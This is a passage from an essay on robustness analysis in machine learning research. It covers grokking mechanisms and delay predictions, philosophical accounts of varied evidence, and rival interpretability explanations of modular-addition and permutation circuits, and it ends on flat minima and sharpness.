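- There is enough data for the network to generalize eventually, but not so much that training loss and test loss move together throughout.
- The network starts out in the lazy regime.

*Position* (2025), a paper on what simple layered linear models can explain, similarly describes grokking as a special case of a badly initialized network. This view makes grokking less mysterious but also less general, because developers normally choose starting weights that avoid lazy training. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formula for the amount of data or training time required, and that the role of optimizers like Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, is still poorly understood.

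### A proof, and a late fall in accuracy

Neither account explains why the jump is often so abrupt. Lyu and colleagues proved that it can be, for homogeneous networks that start with weights of size α (now the scale of the weights, not of the output) and train with a small weight decay λ. The transition happens at a time close to

(1/λ) · ln α

Before time (1/λ) · ln α, weight decay shrinks the weights to a size of about α · e^(−λt) but barely changes their direction. Because the weights are still large, a tiny change in direction is enough to fit the training data, so the network behaves like a lazy one. At time (1/λ) · ln α, the weights have shrunk to a size of about 1. Tiny changes in direction are no longer enough, and the network moves towards the solution that fits the data with the smallest weights. Increasing α from 10 to 100 doubles the waiting time, and so does halving λ. The transition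 is sharp relative to the waiting time. For large enough α, the network is still lazy at 99% of the predicted time and can have left the lazy solution by 101%.

The proof holds in the limit of very large starting weights and infinitely small steps. It also requires the network to output zero at the start and to use a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Lyu and colleagues still saw the predicted dependence on α and λ when they trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97. Without weight decay, that network eventually generalized perfectly, but its test accuracy rose gradually. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) likewise describes a transition that tends to come much later and be less sharp without weight decay. A small amount of weight decay therefore seems to be needed more for the jump to be abrupt than for it to be delayed.

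The same mathematics predicts that a late change can make a network worse. Lyu and colleagues used a simple linear classifier in which early training favours solutions that use many inputs a little, and late training favours solutions that use a few inputs a lot. When only three of 100,000 inputs mattered, test accuracy started low and then jumped to 100%. When they built a dataset that suited the early solution instead, test accuracy reached 100% first and later fell to nearly 50% (chance level), which they call misgrokking. The data determine whether a late transition helps or harms, so knowing only that a network is in the lazy phase is not enough to predict which will happen.

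### Rounding errors that stop learning

The conflict between Power's run and Nanda's depends partly on computer arithmetic. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) studies the softmax, the formula that most classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If the right answer's score is 17 points above another's, and the terms are scaled so that the right answer's is 1, the other's is e^(−17), or about 0.00000004. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sum of the two to exactly 1. When every wrong answer is that far behind, the computed loss is exactly zero and the right answer's score no longer produces any gradient. The researchers call this softmax collapse.

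Networks that have fitted their training data drift towards this point. Once every training example is right, a homogeneous network can lower its loss just by enlarging all its weights, which scales up its output scores without changing any answer. After fitting, the gradients in Prieto's networks pointed largely in this direction. Weight decay counteracts this growth, which may be why it produces grokking so reliably.

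Several experiments support this explanation. In networks without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began, and the collapse began later with 64-bit arithmetic than with 32-bit. It also began sooner with less data, and with little enough data it began before test accuracy had improved at all. When the researchers replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, networks grokked without any regularization on modular addition, another artificial task and 200 MNIST digits. Their weights grew substantially as they did so. When the researchers removed the part of each gradient that only enlarges the weights, the network generalized without delay.

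When a small network fails to grok without weight decay, the cause can be rounding error from limited numerical precision. Nanda's conclusion that regularization was necessary is correct for that setup, but it does not generalize to networks that avoid the rounding error. Rounding error also explains Kumar's counterexample, because making all scores larger does not keep lowering a squared-error loss. The explanation is less complete for deeper networks, since Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize with squared error and no regularization, even in settings where shallower ones did.

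The encoding of the inputs also affects whether grokking occurs. In modular addition, each number is usually encoded as a list of 113 entries, all zero except one. With random binary codes of length 14, memorizing was harder, and training and test accuracy rose together. Conversely, Miller and colleagues induced grokking by adding input dimensions that contained only spurious information. Whether a network groks on the same arithmetic can therefore depend on how easy the inputs are to memorize.

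### Predicting the delay

If the mechanism is right, it should be possible to predict how long a network will take. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, derived a formula for networks trained with AdamW, the version of Adam that most grokking experiments use:

delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V*) / (2κηλ)

Here V_mem is the squared norm of the weights when the network has memorized its training data, V* is the squared norm at which test accuracy jumps, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The correction κ is about 0.24 for a one-layer transformer, because AdamW shrinks the weights more slowly than the simple theory predicts. If the norm has to halve, V_mem/V* is 4, and with η = 0.001 and λ = 1 the delay is about 2,900 steps, compared with 690 without the correction. After setting κ and V* from one configuration, the team predicted the delays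 of 26 other runs with an average error of 18%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest.

In six runs, they also either froze the norm or switched off weight decay as soon as the network had memorized its data. None of the six grokked, while all three runs without an intervention did. This appears to contradict Kumar and Prieto, whose networks grokked while their weights grew, but the setups differ. With AdamW and an ordinary softmax, a network that has already reached a large norm seems to need weight decay to generalize. Liu's transformer generalized promptly at a constant norm, but that norm was small from the start. Softmax collapse might explain why removing weight decay stopped Truong's networks from learning, but it less obviously explains why freezing the norm did too. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal relationship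 between norm and delayed generalization unclear, and the results from these setups don't settle it.

Predicting a delay from calibrated constants is easier than detecting an approaching jump in an unfamiliar network. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) tests whether unusual changes in the probabilities that a small transformer gives to correct answers can warn of a jump. The method is not yet dependable, even on the task that researchers understand best. It gave a warning in four of five runs that grokked, a median of 1,068 steps ahead, but also in six of twelve runs that did not grok. On another group of seeds, it detected none of the jumps.

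### Rankings that reverse

Researchers also want to know which architectures and activation functions grok fastest. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, compared three activation functions, including GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU. Their networks had four hidden layers and learned addition modulo 97 from 20% of the problems. They ran the comparison in two settings, with five seeds each. The first used 256 neurons per layer, a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.002. The second used 512 neurons per layer, a learning rate of 0.03 and a weight decay of 0.0005.

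| Activation function | First setting: runs that grokked, mean delay | Second setting: runs that grokked, mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 45,600 steps |
| ReLU | 2 of 5, 266,000 steps | 5 of 5, 196,800 steps |
| tanh | 3 of 5, 242,667 steps | 2 of 5, 188,000 steps |

A researcher who tried only the first setting would have concluded that GELU prevents grokking, and one who tried only the second would have called it the best choice. Manir and Rupa attribute the reversal to weight decay, which they say was so strong in the first setting that the GELU networks never memorized their training data, so generalization could not lag behind memorization. The comparison can't establish this because the width, learning rate and weight decay all changed together, but a separate experiment supports it. With the width and learning rate of the second setting, GELU networks grokked in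 all three runs at a weight decay of 0.001 and failed even to memorize at 0.002.

This undermines another of the study's main findings. Manir and Rupa report that two-layer networks usually grok, four-layer networks fail in all five runs, and eight-layer networks partly recover if they have stabilizing features such as shortcut connections between layers. They conclude that greater depth requires stabilization. But the four-layer networks that failed used GELU with the width, learning rate and weight decay of the first setting. In the second setting, four-layer GELU networks grokked every time without stabilization. The failure therefore depends on a combination of settings and is not a general effect of depth. The eight-layer networks were also twice as wide.

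Manir and Rupa's comparison between architectures changed twice. An early version found that transformers took 2.18 times as long to grok as simple multilayer networks. After they corrected the transformer's poorly chosen weight decay and learning rate, the ratio fell to 1.11. They then searched for the best weight decay for each architecture and got a ratio of 1.90. They call this result definitive, which seems premature. The transformers averaged 50,800 steps with a standard deviation of 38,745 over five runs, so the standard error of their mean is about 17,000 steps, while the gap between the architectures is only 24,000. In the search that selected this weight decay, three transformers had averaged 24,000 steps, slightly less than the best multilayer networks.

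### Counting runs

When outcomes vary this much between seeds, it makes sense to report the share of runs that grok. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) measured this share in a transformer with only about 12,000 parameters, trained to add modulo 10 on 80% of the problems. The share was 20% with no weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1. Ootani describes this as ten runs at each value, but ten runs cannot give 27%. That figure matches a larger test at the same weight decay, in which 81 of 300 runs grokked. Chance could easily produce the difference between 20% and 27%, but the rise to 90% and the drop to zero are much too large to be explained by chance.

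Ootani counts a run as grokking if its test accuracy ever reaches 70%, and training accuracy was usually only slightly higher than test accuracy while accuracy was rising. These networks therefore generalized suddenly, but without the long period of perfect memorization in Power's example. The percentages are better evidence about the conditions under which a tiny network generalizes at all than about how long generalization is delayed.

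Individual runs were also sensitive to computing details unrelated to the mathematics of training. Changing the number of processor threads from one to four changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. With the same seeds, this changed the outcome of 49 of the 300 runs, while the total that grokked went from 74 to 81, a difference consistent with chance. Moving from a CPU to a GPU changed 19 of 100 outcomes and the total by one. Ootani initially saw large apparent effects from both changes, but these disappeared in the larger paired tests.

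Larger networks show a similar pattern. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained transformers with between 0.8 million and 85 million parameters on modular arithmetic. The networks memorized without generalizing when weight decay was low, grokked in an intermediate range, and collapsed when it was 10. Verma puts the lower boundary at 0.016 for the main transformer and between 0.014 and 0.051 for three other architectures, so weight decay matters in all of them, but the critical value differs between them. The boundary also depends partly on when the researcher stops training. By Truong's formula, halving the weight decay doubles the delay, so a run that appears stuck may only need more time. Of the 20 runs that Verma continued for 20,000 passes through the data, four later lost the ability to generalize.

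### Claims about language models

In 2022, Liu and colleagues had not seen clear signs of grokking in large language models. Others have since reported it in these models, but they don't always mean the same thing by the word. In Power's sense, a network groks only if it trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, reaches nearly perfect accuracy on them, and much later becomes more accurate on held-out examples of the same task.

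In a 2025 study, Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou report grokking during the pretraining of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared when the loss on particular training texts levelled off with when the model improved on benchmarks of mathematics, coding and knowledge. They found that benchmark scores kept improving after the loss had converged, that this happened at different times for different groups of data, and that the model's internal routing of texts meanwhile became simpler and more similar across texts.

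This is evidence that a model can keep changing in useful ways while its loss on some of its training texts is flat, but it meets a looser definition of delayed generalization than Power's. OLMoE was trained on most of its text only about once, so it had little chance to memorize a small set through repetition. The benchmark questions also differ from the training texts, even when they cover the same subject. Scores on them could rise late because answering requires several skills, or because the scoring gives no partial credit.

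An earlier paper by Ang Lv and colleagues, which Prieto's team cites as a sign that grokking may extend to language, uses the term even more loosely. It describes models whose overall pretraining loss falls quickly while their ability to copy text from earlier in a passage lags and then rises abruptly. Olsson and colleagues had already documented this kind of sudden improvement in a single skill. Lv's paper compares that skill with the average loss over all text, and there is no training set on which the model already copies perfectly before the improvement.

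Some image classification researchers also use "grokking" to describe networks that become resistant to deliberately misleading images long after reaching high accuracy on normal ones. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) rejects that usage in its title. The choice of word matters because people tend to apply explanations of the original phenomenon to anything with the same name. Someone who reads that a language model "grokked" may assume that it went through the same internal changes as Nanda's network, but a benchmark score that rises after the loss has levelled off does not show this.

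A stricter test would use material that a language model sees many times, such as a small set of problems in fine-tuning (further training on a narrow dataset). Researchers could hold back problems of the same type, track accuracy on both sets, and repeat the training with different amounts of weight decay. If the delay lengthened as weight decay fell, that would be good evidence that the mechanism from the small networks was causing it. Verma, whose largest network had 85 million parameters, explicitly makes no claims about language models.

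### A theorem with its conditions

The small-network results support a robust theorem of roughly this form:

*For neural networks that learn by gradient descent from a fixed set of examples, other things equal, if the starting features suit the task badly, the scale of the weights or output makes early training lazy, the examples are few enough to fit without generalizing but numerous enough to allow it, and something continues to change the features after the network has fitted them, then test accuracy rises long after training accuracy.*

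In most experiments, weight decay keeps changing the network after it has fit its training examples, until it generalizes. The decay has to be weak enough to let the network fit those examples and strong enough to take effect before training ends. Without weight decay, the remaining training loss can drive the same change, provided that rounding errors don't erase it. The evidence on the length of the delay is narrower. The delay grows with the scale of the initial weights and is roughly inversely proportional to weight decay, but the constants have to be measured again for each architecture.

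The evidence for this version is as varied as robustness analysis requires. It covers different tasks, architectures, loss functions and optimizers, and includes a proof for an idealized case and experiments that remove the delay as well as produce it. The theorem does not cover everything that people call grokking. Miller's linear regression has no features to learn, so a shift from lazy to rich training cannot explain its delay. Widening the theorem to any learner that quickly finds a solution that fits and slowly moves to one that generalizes would come close to restating the effect. The narrower version is more useful because researchers can check most of its conditions in a particular network. They can count how often each example repeats, measure how far the weights have moved from their starting values, and vary the weight decay.

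Ordinary pretraining fails the condition about data, at least for text that the model sees only once. Long fine-tuning on a small dataset could meet it, and a developer who stopped testing when the scores stopped changing might then miss a later change. The theorem predicts an improvement only if the data allow the later solution to generalize better than the early one. Lyu's misgrokking network went through a similar transition and lost its earlier ability to generalize. A safety argument that relies on further training to improve a model therefore needs separate evidence that the later solution is better.

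## Ruling out rival explanations of the same result

Researchers have already trained many small networks that grok modular addition. They would learn little about the cause from another run with the same setup, because rival explanations imply the same outcome. They would learn more by changing the experiment so that the explanations imply different outcomes, with the result surviving if one is right and disappearing if the other is.

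### Pollen and powdered rock

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from the plant *Clarkia pulchella* moving irregularly in water. He thought at first that the motion was peculiar to that plant, but pollen from other plants moved in the same way. So did powdered minerals, which counted against the idea that a vital force in living matter caused the motion. Over the following decades other scientists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion persisted. The physicist Jean Perrin later concluded from these experiments that the motion came from the liquid itself, as Albert Einstein's 1905 work on molecules implied.

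Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, uses this case to work out when a further experiment strengthens a hypothesis. There are five conditions:

1. Past detections. Researchers have already found the result in one or more ways.
2. Success. The favoured hypothesis explains those findings, but so does a rival.
3. Competition. The two hypotheses exclude each other, or accepting the rival leaves the favoured hypothesis with nothing to explain.
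4. Discrimination. Given the past findings, the favoured hypothesis strongly implies that a new method will also find the result, and the rival strongly implies that it will not.
5. New detection. The new method finds the result.

In the powdered rock example, the favoured hypothesis is that water molecules jostle the grains, and the rival is that a vital force moves them. Both causes could have been at work in the pollen, but the hypotheses still compete because someone who accepted the vital force would have had no reason to look for another cause. The rock meets the fourth condition because it should move if molecules cause the motion and stay still if a vital force does.

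Philosophers had usually explained the value of varied evidence by saying that the methods are independent. In William Wimsatt's version, the methods fail for unrelated reasons, so if three methods each mislead with probability 0.2, all three mislead with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. But Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, points out that Brown's experiments were not independent in this sense. They shared the water and the way of suspending the grains, so if either had produced the motion in pollen, it would probably have produced it in rock dust too. The experiments were informative because they differed in the one respect on which the rival explanation depended.

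Ruling out a rival explanation helps more when the rival was plausible. Suppose the two hypotheses are mutually exclusive, and before the new test the favoured one has probability p and the rival has probability q. Schupbach's calculation implies that eliminating the rival raises the favoured hypothesis's probability to at least p/(1 − q). If p is 0.5 and q is 0.4, the new probability is at least 0.83. If q is only 0.01, the guaranteed minimum is about 0.505, so there is little point in ruling out a rival that was already considered very unlikely.

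### Five replications and one new estimator

The same reasoning applies to measurements of neural networks. Suppose a layer's estimated information about its input falls late in training, as it did in the small tanh network. The layer may really lose information, the estimator may produce the fall, or neither may be true, so that any fall is due to chance. In this example, which uses invented numbers throughout, these hypotheses have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A run with this estimator shows a fall with probability 0.9 under either of the first two hypotheses and 0.1 under the third. A run with a different estimator shows a fall with probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the other two.

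The updated probability of each hypothesis is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the observed results under that hypothesis, rescaled so that the updated probabilities add up to 1.

| Evidence | Real loss | Artefact of the estimator | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| One run shows a fall | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Five replications with the same estimator also show it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
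| Instead, one run with a different estimator also shows it | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Instead, one run with a different estimator does not show it | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.12 |

The five replications help rule out chance, but they cannot distinguish a real loss from an artefact. They therefore raise the probability of a real loss only from 0.47 to 0.50, and a thousand more would not raise it further. A single run with a different estimator raises the probability to 0.89 or lowers it to 0.09, depending on the result.

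This assumes the new estimator does not share the old one's flaw. If there is a 50% chance it does, a second fall raises the probability only to 0.64. Saxe and colleagues' three estimators all responded to the size of the neurons' outputs, so their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would have been.

### Evidence with a shared weak point

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, set out what has to be true for several lines of evidence to add up. The strength of one piece of evidence E for a hypothesis H is its likelihood ratio:

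Pr(E | H) / Pr(E | not H)

The ratios of two pieces of evidence multiply if the pieces are conditionally independent, meaning that, once we know whether H is true, neither piece helps us predict the other. Two pieces with a ratio of 3 each then have a combined ratio of 9, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.9. The five replications do not meet this condition because, if no information is really lost, one fall makes it more likely that the estimator is producing falls, and so makes another fall more likely.

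Evidence from different methods can mislead if the methods share a step. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. Fitz-James saw it with both electron and light microscopes, and in cells preserved in several ways. But the evidence relied on a shared sample preparation technique, and most scientists now think mesosomes were artefacts.

An argument with this weakness can still have a true conclusion. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could pass traits from one strain of bacteria to another. All six used samples purified in the same way, and critics reasonably objected that the samples might contain up to 5% protein, too little for the tests of the time to detect. The team still turned out to be right.

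Two findings can each support a hypothesis but together count against it, even when the methods behind them share no steps. In one of Stegenga and Menon's examples, half of the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla. Of these, 60% are blond, 60% have type A blood and 20% are both. Of the other suspects, 40% are blond, 40% have type A blood and 40% are both. Finding a blond hair at the scene raises the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50% to 60%, and so does finding type A blood. Finding both lowers it to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 33%, because the two traits are correlated within each group of suspects. Stegenga and Menon admit that such examples are contrived.

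Conditional independence rules out cases like this, but it guarantees only that the combined evidence is stronger than either piece alone, and the combined evidence may still be weak. Researchers also rarely know enough to check whether it holds. A shared assumption does no harm if it is very well established. For example, two microscopes may both depend on the theory of optics, but few people would worry that they agree only because of that theory.

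### What agreement among models needs

Stegenga and Menon set aside agreement among models, but Schupbach thinks the five conditions apply to models as well as experiments, and gives the Volterra principle as an example. A model that lets prey hide can rule out the explanation that the principle holds only because prey could not hide in the earlier models.

Harris objects that molecules in the water can explain why Brown saw grains moving, but if several computer models predict that a treatment will eradicate a disease, the fact that it will cannot by itself explain their predictions. The hypothesis must also include the claim that the models are adequate for telling whether the treatment works. Similarly, a person's weight explains the reading on a bathroom scale only if the scale works. There must also be a reason why the models are adequate. A model that assumes the liver breaks down a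 drug, when the kidneys actually remove it, could still predict the right concentration in the blood by luck.

Harris then argues that Schupbach's conditions cannot hold when the models make incompatible assumptions about the real system. Suppose two climate models use different equations for clouds and both predict the same minimum amount of warming. Someone who thinks at most one set of equations can be adequate has to reject the hypothesis that both models are adequate. If they instead think the difference doesn't matter, they already expect the models to agree and have no rival explanation to rule out.

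Harris argues that the conditions also fail for a scientist who is undecided between these two views, because they fail on each view. This doesn't seem to follow. An undecided scientist gives some probability to both models being adequate, and some to the rival explanation that the prediction depends on one model's cloud equations. When the other model makes the same prediction, the rival explanation becomes less likely, and it becomes more likely that both models are adequate. The conditions apply to the scientist's beliefs before the comparison, and those beliefs can meet them.

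The point about adequacy is more convincing, but agreement between models can still be evidence. Harris describes a room in which exactly one person witnessed a murder. If everyone in the room independently names the same suspect, the investigator should become more confident, even though all but one of them are guessing or lying. Similarly, when more models agree on a result, it becomes more likely that at least one adequate model gives it, but only if the models cover a good range of the plausible possibilities.

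### Small networks as objects and as stand-ins

Harris's objection has little force when a hypothesis is about small networks themselves. For example, if one-layer transformers learn modular addition by building a circuit of rotations, that directly explains why researchers find such a circuit when they train one. The researchers still need a sound method of analysis, as Brown did.

The objection applies fully when the small network stands in for a language model. Even if language models build hidden circuits while their test scores stay flat, that would not explain why a one-layer network did so on modular addition. Explaining both would require a more general hypothesis, such as that any network trained by gradient descent under certain conditions builds such circuits. This hypothesis has the form of a robust theorem, and the claim that the language model meets its conditions is the transfer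 premise again.

Experiments on small networks can rule out some rivals to the general hypothesis, but they can't rule out that the result is caused by something all the networks share, such as heavy repetition of the training data.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Nanda's modular addition circuit makes a good test of Schupbach's account, because other researchers later found a rival to it. For each frequency w, the network represents the inputs a and b by the cosines and sines of w · a and w · b. It multiplies these to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b), and then gives every possible answer c the score

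cos(w(a + b − c))

This score is highest when c is the right answer. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the Clock and found that similar networks can use a different one.

They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, the mechanism that sets how much each input contributes to the result, and others had constant attention, which weights every input equally. A typical network of each kind placed the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy. Attention makes it easy to multiply the two inputs, as the Clock requires. The network with constant attention averaged the two points on the circle instead, and used the position of the midpoint to find the answer, as if it were finding the right slice of a pizza. The midpoint is

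cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Its direction from the centre gives half the angle of the sum, but points the opposite way whenever the first cosine is negative. Absolute values remove this ambiguity, and ReLU neurons can compute them easily, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score is then approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour clock, where w is 30°, the Clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 1 + 3 and 1 + 7. The Pizza algorithm gives it 0.87 for 1 + 3 but 0 for 1 + 7, because 1 and 7 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the circle. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles with different frequencies.

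Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart:

| Test | Clock predicts | Pizza predicts | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the numbers lie on circles? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Similarity of the gradients for the two inputs | Below 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, relative to all pairs | High | Low | 0.85 | 0.17 |
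| With only one circle left, does accuracy depend on a − b? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The gradients differ because the Pizza adds the inputs first, so a small change to either has the same effect. The Clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

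Much of Nanda and colleagues' original evidence would fit either algorithm, because both rely on a few frequencies and would fail without them. The Clock formula, summed over the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. This is better evidence for the Clock, since the Pizza's extra factor should have made the fit worse. Nanda's team was not trying to rule out the Pizza, which nobody had described yet. Training the same network with more seeds would probably not have revealed the Pizza, because it became common only when Zhong and colleagues weakened the attention.

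The comparison leaves a lot unexplained. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the network with ordinary attention, the right answer's score varied with a + b, which the Clock formula does not predict. They suggest the network's last step is imperfect. They also trained many one-layer networks of varying width and attention strength, and only 34% of those that learned the task had circular embeddings by their strict criterion. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. The rest may use still other algorithms.

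### Two accounts of shuffling five cards

The Clock and the Pizza describe different networks, but in a related case, two teams built and trained their networks in the same way and disagreed about how those networks work. Each network had to combine two shuffles of five cards into the single shuffle that has the same effect. There are 120 possible shuffles, and each network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

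In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda explain these networks with representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On their account, the network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs. For each possible answer c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum, the trace, is highest when c is the right answer, because undoing c then cancels the combined shuffle exactly. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

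The main network analyzed used two representations. The sign representation records only whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, while the standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together they explained 85% of the variance in the network's scores. Deleting the part of the hidden layer that matched the combined shuffle's standard matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 expected from random guessing. Deleting the parts that matched the separate inputs made no difference.

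In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) looked at what individual neurons receive before the ReLU. For almost every neuron, each input shuffle contributed one of only a few values. The shuffles that contributed the same value formed a set called a coset, such as all the shuffles that move card 1 to place 3.

Suppose a neuron helps determine whether the combined shuffle moves card 1 to place 5. One input shuffle moves card 1 to place j, and the other moves the card in place k to place 5, so the combined shuffle moves card 1 to place 5 only if j = k. As j goes from 1 to 5, the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the one shuffle, and as k goes from 1 to 5, it receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the other. The total is zero only if j = k. ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. If either neuron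 is active, card 1 does not go to place 5. The network can identify the combined shuffle by ruling out the wrong ones among the 25 combinations of card and place.

Most of the evidence for the matrix account also fits the coset account. Any quantity that depends only on where a shuffle puts one card is a weighted sum of entries from the standard matrix, plus a constant. Neurons that use the cosets defined by one card's position will therefore pass a test for the standard representation, and deleting that representation will also destroy a coset circuit. The final scores may not distinguish the accounts either, because the trace for the standard representation is one less than the number of cards that c and the right answer put in the same place. A circuit that counts those matching cards therefore ranks the answers in the same order.

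For the neurons that handle even and odd shuffles, the two accounts agree completely. Let s be 1 for an even shuffle and −1 for an odd one. In Stander and colleagues' example, the neuron computes

ReLU(s(a) − s(b)) = ½(1 + s(a) − s(b) − s(a)s(b))

The last term contains the sign of the combined shuffle. The three terms that vary contribute equally, so each should account for a third of the neuron's variance. Chughtai's team measured 33.3% for each.

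The values before the ReLU distinguish the matrix account from the coset account. If a neuron received an arbitrary mixture of the 16 entries in a standard matrix, it could receive a different value for each of the 120 shuffles, so the matrix account gives no reason to expect only a handful of values. The coset account also explains how ReLU neurons can do the work of matrix multiplication. Chughtai's team worked this out explicitly only for the sign representation. Stander and colleagues then tested their proposed circuit with causal experiments.

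Chughtai's team had repeated its analysis on seven different groups (systems of operations like these shuffles), with two architectures and four seeds for each. The team also trained 50 networks on the five-card task and found that which representations the networks used, and how many, varied with the seed. These runs are good evidence that the networks' internal structure broadly follows representation theory. But like the five replications that shared an estimator, they do little to decide between the two accounts of the shuffling networks, because a coset circuit could have passed the same tests. Stander and colleagues conclude that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

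### Looking for a common algorithm

The two accounts may be compatible, since the network could use cosets to carry out the matrix calculation. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues tried to combine them into a more complete explanation, and tested it by turning it into a mathematical proof that a given network has at least a certain accuracy. Running a network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles also establishes its accuracy, but a correct and sufficiently detailed explanation should allow a proof that needs less computation. Their proof ran about three times faster than checking every pair, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained on five-card shuffles. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

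Using an explanation to prove a guarantee about a network's behaviour is a harder test than deleting a representation, because a proof can't skip the gaps that a vague explanation leaves. The test also measures how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. A weak guarantee is harder to interpret, because the explanation might be wrong for that network, or right but not precise enough for a good proof.

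*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the various circuits for modular addition are also versions of one algorithm. Earlier results seemed to contradict this. One-layer transformers used between three and eight frequencies, while networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are possible values for each input, and changing the training settings could change the circuit. The proposed algorithm is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Each frequency in the network similarly narrows down the possible answers, and several frequencies together leave only one.

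The Clock and the Pizza both fit this description, so tests that tell them apart cannot refute it. Testing it requires a rival that does not fit, such as an algorithm that does not combine partial information from several frequencies. Zhong's many networks without circular embeddings are a natural place to look for one. The broad description may be enough to judge whether networks converge on similar solutions, but it does not predict what happens when someone removes part of a network. With only one circle left, Zhong's Pizza network got 33% of the sums right and failed on pairs where the Pizza formula predicts errors, whereas the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on how far apart the two numbers were.

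## Flat minima, emergent abilities and the choice of measure

Two well-known claims about neural networks depend on how researchers define the quantity they measure. One is that networks generalize better when training ends in a flat region of the loss. The other is that language models gain some abilities suddenly as they get larger. Both effects can disappear when researchers change the definition but keep the same network, much as compression did when they changed the estimator of mutual information.

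### Why flat minima were expected to generalize

One can picture a network's loss as a landscape with a height for every setting of the weights. Training ends near a minimum, a low point in this landscape. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change a little, and sharp if the loss rises steeply. The landscape for new examples should look like a slightly shifted copy of the one for the training examples. A small shift raises the loss only a little at a flat minimum but can raise it a lot at a sharp one. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates the idea that flat minima generalize better from a second idea that the explanation also needs, that gradient descent tends to end in flat minima.

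*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) found evidence that training with large batches leads to sharper minima and lower accuracy on new data. The team trained six networks on images or speech, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. Both versions fitted the training data about equally well, but the large-batch networks were 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points less accurate on test data. To measure sharpness, the team searched for the highest loss within a small box around the final weights. For one image classifier, the sharpness score averaged 9 with small batches and 925 with large ones. The team suggested that the randomness of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima.

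Batch size could also affect sharpness and generalization separately. One pass through 50,000 images takes 196 weight updates with batches of 256, but only ten with batches of 5,000. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes work in which the accuracy gap disappeared once researchers adjusted the number of updates. Keskar's team trained every network until its loss stopped improving, so too little training is a less obvious explanation for their result.

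The team's own follow-up experiments raise a more direct difficulty, because at least some sharp minima generalized well. When the team added rotated, shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, large batches did at least as well as small ones on two of four image networks. The sharpness scores of these two large-batch networks were still 469 and 271, compared with 9 and 13 for small batches without the extra images.

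### The same function at a sharper minimum

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the usual definitions of sharpness can give different values for networks that compute exactly the same function. The two-weight ReLU network is enough to show how:

f(x) = a · ReLU(w · x)

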